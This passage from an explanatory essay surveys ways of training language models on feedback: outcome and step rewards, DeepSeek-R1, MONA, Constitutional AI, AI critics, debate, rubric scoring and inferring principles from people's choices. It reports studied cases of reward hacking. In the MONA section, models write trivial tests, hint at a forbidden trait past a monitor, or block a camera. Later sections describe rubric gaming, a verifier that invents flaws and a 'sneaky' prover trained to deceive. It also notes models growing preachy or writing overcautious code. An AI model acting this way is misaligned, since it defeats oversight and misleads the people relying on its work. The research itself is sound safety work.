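Halving the error takes four times as many solutions. If the number of steps doubles and C doesn't change, keeping the error the same takes eight times as many. This increase is substantial, but it is much slower than the exponential growth that researchers had feared.

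The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true rule is among the candidates, and that C is not too large. The first assumption fails in the pens example if the step rewards are meant to measure soundness. Adding up marks for sound steps would give the solution with two errors a lower total, but the answer check gives it full marks. Matching the totals recovers step rewards that explain the results, but these may differ from the marks a careful reader would give.

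The condition on C is also hard to satisfy for language models. The saving in Jia and colleagues' result comes from different solutions passing through the same situation. If the situation includes all the text so far, two solutions that have diverged can never share a situation again, and the saving disappears.

Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards based on the chance of success, like the 0.75 above. They proved that using the chance itself as the reward can mislead a model in training, but using how much the step changes that chance is safe. If the model had a 90% chance of success before a step and 75% after it, the step did harm, even though 0.75 looks like a good score.

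Emadi examines long processes in which C grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the theorem gives little help. Each later step can make it harder to tell a good early step from a bad one, for instance when both lead to similar work. If every step preserves at most 85% of the remaining signal, at most about 0.03% is left after 50 steps.

Emadi illustrates this with a factory that makes computer chips in 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. At 85%, the final tests can reveal problems up to about 47 stages back, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. At 90%, the tests can reveal problems up to 72 stages back, so no earlier inspection is needed. Repeating the process many times from the same point helps only a little if the attempts resemble each other. When the results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most ten independent ones.

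On this account, step labels are optional for a three-line sum but may be essential for arguments hundreds of steps long, which are also the hardest for people to check.

### Why DeepSeek trained on answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek used outcome feedback to train an influential reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the quality of its reasoning.

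For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and training compared each solution's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct and we ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in a correct solution more likely, including any steps that were wrong but didn't change the final answer.

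During training, the model's accuracy on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It also began to check its work and try other approaches without being taught to. The developers had suspected that reasoning patterns defined by people would limit what the model could discover.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on these tasks. In large training runs, models find ways to score well without doing what the developers want, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had tried step rewards early on and also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

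The difficulty of defining and judging steps is specific to process feedback, but reward hacking also affects outcome feedback. DeepSeek rejected outcome-trained reward models for reasoning for that reason and instead checked answers by fixed rules, which works only where such rules exist. For general requests, the company still used reward models, but only in the last 400 rounds of training, because longer use risked reward hacking.

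Training on answers also left R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. It also used a reward model to check both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content. In effect, DeepSeek was again judging parts of the process, though not whether the steps were logically sound.

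### Judging steps for safety

The safety argument for judging each step applies to tasks where developers have no reliable way to check the answer, or where a capable system could corrupt the check. A developer who has a reliable check and wants only better answers could reasonably ignore the steps.

The research organisation Ought made this argument in an essay known as *Supervise process, not outcomes*. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) points out that people often trust a result because they understand how it came about. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its plan and parts were well understood, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to learn from. Outcomes are also hard to learn from for many important questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over several decades or the consequences of a new policy, because they become known too late to use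 for training.

Ought proposes breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, so that people can demonstrate and judge each one. In a review of medical studies, for example, one task might be to decide whether a study's participants resemble the patient. An AI business adviser could learn from decisions that look good to a careful supervisor before they are carried out, instead of from the profits that follow.

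Uesato and colleagues' second concern is that outcome measures can't fully distinguish things that are good from things that seem good. A sufficiently capable system might find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work. In their example, an assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction over many conversations could score higher by gradually shifting the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences would not raise the score of the earlier action that caused it.

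Ought concedes that developers have a strong incentive to train on outcomes. They can almost always improve a system on a given measure by training all its parts together, but the parts then no longer have meanings that people can check. Image recognition and language processing both moved from structured systems to ones trained as a whole.

Google DeepMind researchers turned the idea into a training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for the rewards that come after it. A model can therefore learn to take an innocent-looking step that sets up a trick later on. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the two are separated:

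- Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as sensible in advance.

The researchers compared the two methods in three small experiments, giving both the same rewards. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it had never seen.

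Another model had to summarise loan applications, leaving out a personal characteristic it was supposed to ignore, and then decide on each application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the characteristic. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at it by making some summaries sound more critical than others, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on the characteristic. In the third experiment, a simple simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in front of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and collect the reward twice. MONA prevented this.

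Step feedback alone was not enough to stop this, since the models with ordinary training received it too. The protection depended on denying each step credit for later rewards and on having the overseer judge the step before seeing its result. The hinting came back when the researchers replaced the forecast in the loan task with the result of letting a fixed model finish the decision. Automatic step labels work in much the same way, so a developer who uses them to save money may lose the safety benefit of judging steps.

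Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user, and that training can still reward a model for persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. MONA also rules out brilliant steps that nobody understands in advance. It would have made it hard for the Go program AlphaGo to learn a move it played in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they think better monitoring is enough for those.

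Their advice seems to conflict with the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which chatbots became more useful when raters saw a simulated purchase before judging them. Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is a single-step problem with other possible remedies, and that judging by foresight will be safer once systems are far more capable than people. Nobody has tested that claim on such systems. The disagreement is about whether people are worse at predicting the value of a step or at protecting the measurement of its result. Another weakness of judging written steps is that the model may not have used them to reach its answer.

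### Correct steps and understanding

By 2026, AI systems could solve major open problems in mathematics, and some mathematicians objected to treating solutions as the goal. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it almost certainly required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage that process.

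This is a strong objection to judging mathematics by its results, but it only partly supports judging steps. A proof can be valid in every line without helping readers understand why the theorem is true. A reward model that scored each step for correctness would give that proof the highest score, whereas people who grade whole proofs can also ask for clarity. The medallists want ideas that people can take up and use, which requires good explanation as much as sound logic.

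Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objection will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and some human proofs run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully understand. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will have to interpret what AI systems produce, as they already do with each other's work.

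## The case for written criticism and grading criteria

A written critique can show both where an argument goes wrong and what is wrong with it, while a step label shows only where. If someone writes that the popularity reply "treats the colleague only as a threat to the user's reputation", the developer learns which part of the reply to change and why. Advocates say that critiques make each judgement more useful and let people read what a model is learning from. The main doubts are whether models use the criticism and whether critics can put what matters into words.

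A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a reply has one of 16 equally likely faults, a sentence that names the fault carries four bits, because it takes four yes-or-no questions to narrow 16 possibilities down to one. In the business plan example, a critic who wrote that the flattering answer "hides the weak sales forecast" would have pointed to honesty rather than brevity straight away, provided the sentence was true and the model understood it.

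Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so it can't use written criticism directly. A common solution is to have the model rewrite its answer in response to the criticism. The developer can then train the model to imitate the revision, or record the revision as better than the original and train on that preference.

### Learning from a revised answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues used written criticism to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, a hired worker read a model's summary and described its most important shortcoming. The model wrote five revisions and selected the one it judged to best address the criticism. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-3 to produce the selected revisions.

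After the model was trained on 5,000 examples, people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure for a model trained to imitate human summaries was 28.9%. This advantage was small, given an uncertainty of about 1.7 percentage points in each figure.

The criticism accounted for only part of the improvement. When the model revised its summaries without criticism, people still preferred the revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time. Criticism raised this to 63.9%, and selecting the best of the five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The selected revisions addressed the worker's main point 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions made without the criticism. Current models follow instructions far more reliably, but checking how much a model would have improved its answer without criticism is still worthwhile.

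### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human critic with the model itself. They wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm, chosen in what they call an ad hoc way, and had the model criticise its own replies against them. With an invented principle about fairness, the procedure would handle the expense claim like this:

1. The model writes the popularity reply, which advises talking to the colleague first because a report might make the user unpopular.
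2. A fixed instruction asks the model to identify ways in which the reply is unfair to people outside the conversation. The model writes that the reply ignores the chance of an honest mistake.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite that removes the unfairness. The model now advises talking to the colleague first because the error may be innocent.
4. The model criticises and revises the new reply under another principle, picked at random. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds.
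5. The developer trains a pre-trained model to give the revised replies to the original question.

In the next stage, the newly trained model writes two replies to a request, and another AI model, instead of a person, chooses between them using one of the principles. For example, it might pick the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, and then uses it to train the model further, as with human preferences.

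Neither stage uses the critiques as training data. The first trains the model on the revised replies, and the second records only which reply was preferred. The model can learn from the reason for a revision if the revised reply states it, as the fairness reply does, but not if the critique leads only to a gentler tone.

People who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful than an equally helpful model trained on human judgements of harm. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method, because the researchers told these people to prefer replies that engaged with a request, while the older human judgements had often rewarded evasive ones. Too much training also made the model scold users or reassure them with stock phrases such as "you are valued and worthy exactly as you are".

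Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary, by asking models to revise their replies without critiquing them first. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference to large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were usually less harmful than the original replies. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a model would have made much the same revision without the critique, the critique is weak evidence of the model's reasons.

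### Applying new principles

A model trained with Constitutional AI learns one fixed set of principles. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude also explains its rules, but it too is settled before training. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, instead train models to apply whatever principles come with a request. For example, an employer could tell an office chatbot that people deserve a hearing before anyone reports them. The chatbot would draft its advice on the expense claim, criticise the draft against that principle, and then keep or revise it.

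The models first learned the routine from examples written mostly by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a model when an AI judge found that its final reply followed the principles better than its draft. Training also compared the draft with a reply from the original, untrained model. Without that comparison, a model could have earned rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them.

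The researchers tested five models on principles absent from their training. A different AI judge preferred the trained models in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which had the same principles in their instructions. The trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons with original models instructed to criticise and revise their drafts. On medical and financial questions, which were new to them, the trained models won 51.5% to 90.5% of comparisons with the original models. One of the trained models also beat a version trained with Constitutional AI about 77% of the time on the new principles.

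In a check with 162 people, they also preferred the trained model, though slightly less often than the judge did. The trained model's advantage came partly from revising its drafts more often. When the researchers counted only cases in which both models had revised, one trained model's win rate fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, which is within the margin of error of a tie.

Unlike Constitutional AI, this method produces a model that writes a critique users can read each time it answers. But the main rewards came from comparing replies, so a poor critique followed by a good revision could still score well. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the final replies may not follow from the reasoning written above them.

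### Critics that help human judges

Critiques can also help people judge answers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw eight of these critiques while looking for faults found about 50% more than people without them.

People might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found this flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The researchers considered 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the rest.

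*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model built at OpenAI to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. For bugs that a model had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

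The critic also found problems outside programming, in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second reviewer working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the first covers only answers the critic picked out.

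CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than it did alone. OpenAI reported that reviewers preferred critiques written by a person with CriticGPT's help to those written by an unassisted person more than 60% of the time. The researchers did not test whether better critiques led to a better model after training.

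OpenAI later put a more capable code reviewer into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which can search a whole codebase and run the code. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed changes from outside the company each day. When it comments on a change, the programmer edits the code 52.7% of the time.

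The team let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. For training models, they prefer a critic that catches as many errors as possible, even if it is oversensitive. They warn that a model trained too heavily on such a critic's feedback may write overcautious code, so a developer can't assume that the critic people find most helpful is also the best one for training.

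A single critic can mislead a judge who cannot check its claims. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, therefore uses two models that argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Early experiments on reading comprehension often failed to make judges more accurate, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). In later experiments, summarised in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while results for weaker AI judges were mixed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that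 even true evidence can mislead a judge if a debater frames it selectively.

### Scoring answers with a rubric

Developers can also write their criticisms in advance, as a rubric. Each request usually has its own list of criteria, and an AI judge decides which an answer meets. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on open-ended questions, such as medical ones, that have no single correct answer to check. Experts write some rubrics, and models generate others from good sample answers.

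Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for turning the marks into a reward:

score = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features avoided) / total weight

The table applies it to the expense claim, with invented criteria and weights. The padded reply mentions in passing that the error may be innocent and suggests opening words, but still tells the user to decide based on what will be popular.

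| Criterion | Weight | Fairness reply | Popularity reply | Padded popularity reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the error may be innocent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Advises talking to the colleague first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests words to open the conversation | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Avoids making popularity the deciding reason | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 12 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The rubric correctly ranks the fairness reply above the original popularity reply, but the padded reply beats both. A developer could weight the last criterion more heavily or weight all criteria equally, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. With equal weights, the fairness reply and the padded reply would tie. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) criticises adding up points because answers with different strengths can earn the same reward. It instead treats the pattern of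 marks as evidence of the answer's overall quality.

Models can also exploit mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a stronger AI judge, then had three leading models check the judge's marks. Among criteria for which a model had just begun to receive credit, the share where all three checkers rejected the credit rose during training with the weak judge, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

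Both judges often gave full credit to answers that met only one of two requirements, or read claims into answers that weren't there. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which answers get high marks by claiming to be correct. Its remedy is to make the judge quote the text that supports each mark and give no credit for merely claiming to be correct.

### Grading proofs and checking the grader

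A judge can also give the right mark for the wrong reasons. DeepSeek dealt with this problem when it moved from rewarding final answers to grading whole proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier model to list the faults in a proof and then mark it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. At first, the verifier's reward depended on the format of its report and on how close its mark was to an expert's.

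The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark and inventing the flaws, just as a model rewarded only for final answers can earn full reward with faulty reasoning. The researchers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the mark, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the same checking model supplied those scores. The marks were as accurate as before.

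The model that writes the proofs also has to criticise and mark its own work. Provided that it keeps to the required format, its reward is:

0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × accuracy of its own mark × quality of its self-criticism

If the model writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, it earns nothing. If it admits that the proof fails and correctly explains why, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore gains from honest self-criticism, but much more from fixing the faults before it finishes.

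The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. AI systems have since proved much harder results, but the experiment is still a useful example of training in which the content of a criticism affects the reward. It also shows how quickly automatic checks can replace people, since they had entirely replaced expert marking by the last two rounds of training.

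### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions whose faults are easier to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model by rewarding it for convincing a smaller verifier. The large model had to do this with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution, so it learned to look for subtle errors.

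People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, although no human had judged solutions during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the procedure also produces a model good at deceiving people.

Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the earlier method reached 60% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. In a small experiment, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's solutions and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the earlier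 method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it reaches the same answer as the original, so its argument may be completely different from the solver's. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how somebody found it. It matters more in the expense case, where a second model could rewrite the popularity reply as the fairness reply. The advice and its justification would then be sound, but popularity would still guide the first model.

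### What is easiest to put into words

Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at recognising a poor answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and that this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

Rubrics have a similar gap. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that ruled something out or required the judge to check whether a claim was true. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or irrelevant.

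These omissions affected what the models learned. Even when the medical model was trained with the stronger judge, the three checkers' verdict on it depended on whether they used the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of requests, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The researchers did not prove that the choice of criteria caused the decline, but the checkers could clearly recognise faults that the rubric did not penalise.

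A choice between whole answers can reflect faults like these even if nobody describes them. This may explain why Scheurer and colleagues got their best results by combining both kinds of feedback. They trained a reward model on people's choices and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on criticism. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones 50.8% of the time, up from 31.3% for the criticism-trained model alone. The combination also beat choices alone, so each kind of feedback seems to have added something the other lacked.

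The best argument for written criticism is that people can see what it leaves out. Bai and colleagues point out that anyone can read and object to a short list of principles, unlike tens of thousands of preference labels, whose combined effect nobody can feasibly summarise. A developer who notices padded replies can add a criterion against padding.

Written criticism won't always reveal what someone disliked, though. Somebody might object that the popularity reply is unfair to the colleague because that objection is easy to put into words, when they really disliked its cynical tone. A model trained on the objection alone could learn to mention fairness and stay just as cynical. The developer would probably find out only by showing the same person the new reply beside a kinder one and asking which they preferred.

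## The case for asking people why they prefer what they prefer

In the "flurk in my glooben" example from Bell and colleagues, a person preferred the longer of two replies. The choice alone suggests "give detailed answers", but the person's written complaint about a dismissive tone suggests "don't brush people off", which could favour a short answer next time.

Advocates of asking people for their reasons think that a one-sentence explanation can resolve ambiguities that might remain after many more choices. A reason also shows the developer what the person cares about, so it can become a principle for judging other answers, whereas a critique only explains how to fix one answer. The evidence for this approach is weaker than the argument for it, though. People may misreport their own reasons, and few experiments have separated the effect of the reasons from that of other changes made at the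 same time.

### Working backwards from choices to principles

Developers already have large collections of choices without reasons, and they can ask a model to guess what the reasons were. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced a method for doing this. In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to choose between answers. The inverse method starts from people's choices and looks for principles that would lead a model to make the same ones. Formally, it seeks the list c, of at most n principles, that maximises

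agreement(people's choices, the choices a model makes when it follows c)

A language model reads each pair of answers, with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group at random. The language model then judges which answer in each pair each remaining principle favours, or whether the principle is irrelevant to that pair. The final list contains the principles whose correct predictions most outnumber their wrong ones, excluding any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs.

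Ordinary choices are a weak test of this method because a language model's preferences overlap with people's, so it can predict their choices without a list. The researchers therefore reversed the choices in one dataset, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the rejected answer 27% of the time without a list, and 66% of the time with a list inferred from 65 other reversed choices.

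The method can also expose patterns that few people would give as reasons for their choices. Across about 13,000 choices from three datasets, a principle that favoured overly long answers matched 52% to 58% of the choices it applied to, and one that favoured numbered lists matched 62% to 73%.

A principle that matches someone's choices isn't necessarily their reason for making them. Findeis and colleagues accept that several lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well, and that they can't tell whether anyone used the principles their method finds. In the flurk example, a model asked to explain the choice could propose "select the more detailed reply", and that principle would survive the later steps if longer replies usually won elsewhere in the dataset.

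### Building a constitution from stated reasons

Bell and colleagues adapted the inverse method to use a public dataset, HelpSteer2, in which people had written down why they preferred one answer to another. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each person's reasons as candidate principles. One person preferred a reply because it gave a structured plan for explaining a topic, and the model turned this into a principle about providing clear and detailed plans.
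2. A program clusters candidates that have similar meanings. It requires a minimum similarity instead of a fixed number of clusters, so an unusual principle can keep a cluster to itself.
3. The language model summarises the five candidates closest to the centre of each cluster as a single principle.
4. The language model uses each summary to predict people's choices, and the principles with the highest scores enter the constitution.

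A principle's score is its number of right predictions / (number of relevant choices + 9). The added 9 lowers the scores of principles that are rarely relevant. The table compares this score with the inverse method's count, using invented figures for 100 choices.

| Principle | Relevant choices | Right | Wrong | Inverse method: right − wrong | Bell and colleagues: right / (relevant + 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
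| Prefer the more detailed reply | 90 | 52 | 38 | 14 | 0.53 |
| Prefer the less dismissive reply | 20 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0.55 |
| Avoid dangerous advice | 2 | 2 | 0 | Dropped as too rare | 0.18 |

The inverse method ranks detail above tone, but the newer score puts tone slightly ahead. Both methods would probably drop the principle about dangerous advice, although it was right every time it applied. So even when people supply the reasons, these methods use people's choices to determine which reasons to keep.

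Bell and colleagues recognised that reasons given for everyday choices would leave gaps. Developers have already trained most chatbots to avoid dangerous advice, so people seldom see or mention it. The researchers therefore took five of their constitution's ten principles from PRISM, a survey that had asked people what principles AI systems should follow in general, before they talked to any of the models in the study. These statements came with no choices to predict, so the method favoured the clusters of statements closest in meaning, as a rough sign of agreement.

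### Whether the reasons made the difference

Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare this constitution with one that the inverse method had produced from the HelpSteer2 choices alone. For their own use, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 the older kind. For governing AI across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie. Forty-three people thought the new constitution was more morally grounded, 2 thought it was less so, and 6 saw no difference.

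Another 50 people rated individual principles, three from each constitution, without seeing either full list. They showed no significant preference for either constitution's principles. The clearest difference, on fairness, slightly favoured the principles inferred from choices.

Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation may be that few people object to a sensible principle when they see it alone. The average ratings for personal use were 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, which left little room for either set to stand out. People who read two complete lists can also notice what one leaves out.

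Most of the principles in the list inferred from choices were about style, such as using clear paragraphs and giving detailed answers. The list left out much of what the new constitution included, such as avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. People wrote 102 comments explaining their overall preferences. In the 70 comments where they valued safety, ethics or fairness, they always favoured the new constitution.

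These themes probably came mostly from the survey of general values. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons people gave for their choices, compared with 10.7% of the survey's value statements. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%. The main comparison didn't include a constitution built from reasons alone, so the 41 to 10 result can't show how much the reasons contributed.

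The same problem affects another experiment, in which the researchers trained one copy of a small language model on each constitution. They gave both copies 100 requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers classified the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of those from the other model. Both models scored about 62% on a test of general knowledge. A principle against harmful information could explain the safer answers whether or not anyone had given reasons for their choices.

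A cleaner test would be to train two reward models on the same choices and give only one of them people's reasons. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with a simulated robot that had to cross rough ground without hitting obstacles. In 350 comparisons, people watched two routes, chose the better one and selected their reasons from a fixed list that included safe clearance, a shorter path and smoother movement.

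The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons from the same internal description of a route. That description had to include some information about the distance to obstacles for the model to predict when people would select "safe clearance". The researchers hoped the model would score new routes on the qualities people actually cared about, instead of on accidental differences between the routes they had seen.

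Nayak and colleagues compared four versions of the reward model. One learned from choices alone, one added reasons, one added a penalty on large or rapidly changing scores, and one added both. They report that reasons gave the reward model richer guidance than choices alone and made it easier to interpret. However, they tested its predictions on only 35 held-out comparisons out of 350. The robot reached its goal in 77.5% of attempts when it trained on both people's judgements and the task's own reward, compared with 67.5% on the task's reward alone, but this doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reasons rather than the choices.

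A fixed list makes reasons quick to collect and easy to use in training, but it limits people to the reasons the researchers thought of. The person who found the flurk reply dismissive could have given that reason only if the list included it.

### Training on choices with reasons attached

Most experiments that attach reasons to choices in language model training don't ask people for the reasons. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had a language model write them. It saw a request, two answers and the recorded choice, and explained why the winner might be better. The researchers then extended direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. The extended method maximises

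log P(recorded choice) + γ × log P(written reason, given the choice)

The first term is the usual one, and γ sets how heavily the reason is weighted. When γ is 1, the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of the choice and the reason. A model that learned that the longer flurk reply won would also learn to write an explanation of why.

With reasons attached, the method matched ordinary training on choices using as little as a third of the data. With equal data, it raised the model's win rate against its starting version by 8 to 9 percentage points. It also reduced the model's tendency to write long answers. When the reasons mentioned conciseness, the model's answers became significantly shorter, so the content of the reasons appears to have affected what the model learned.

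That is encouraging for advocates of learning from reasons, but it also makes a wrong reason more harmful. The model that wrote the explanations had information about which answer had won, but not about why the person had chosen it. If it had attributed the longer flurk reply's win to thoroughness, training would have reinforced the mistake that asking people is supposed to prevent.

*RationalRewards* (2026) uses the same approach for images and explains why developers tell the model which image people preferred. Even Gemini 3 Pro, a strong model at the time, chose a different image than people did about 30% of the time. If a model has to choose before explaining, many of its explanations will be for an image people didn't prefer. In *RationalRewards*, a larger model therefore gets the human choice as a hint and writes a reason that fits it. A smaller model then learns to produce both the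 reason and the choice without the hint.

The hint keeps the explanation consistent with the choice but doesn't guarantee that it is true. Both experiments show that detailed text about why one answer might be better can help a model learn. It is still unclear whether people's own reasons, which cost far more to collect, would help more.

### An agent that learns from corrected reasons

A developer can also store people's reasons as explicit rules instead of using them to adjust a model's parameters. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that works this way. When the agent does something wrong, a judge names the right act and the reason for it. The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to do its job efficiently, but its rules determine which actions it may take.

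Their example is a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If the robot moves onto a square where somebody is standing, it pushes them into the water. People also fall in by accident, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. Two rules cover these situations:

- If a person is on the bridge, wait.
- If a person is drowning, rescue them.

The rules follow a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason supports an action by default but a more important reason can override it. A rule is triggered when its condition is true. It is defeated when a triggered rule of higher rank requires something incompatible. A rule binds the robot if it is triggered, undefeated and compatible with the rules the robot has decided to follow. The rules the robot decides to follow must be exactly the rules that bind it.

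Usually this is easy. If somebody is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, only the waiting rule applies, so the robot waits. It is hard when one person is drowning, another is on the bridge, and the robot can reach the drowning person only by crossing. Both rules then apply, but the robot can't follow both. The table shows its options.

| Rules the robot might follow | If the rules have no ranking | If rescue ranks higher |
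|---|---|---|
| Wait | Acceptable | Rejected, because the rescue rule defeats it |
| Rescue | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Both | Rejected, because the robot can't do both | Rejected for the same reason |
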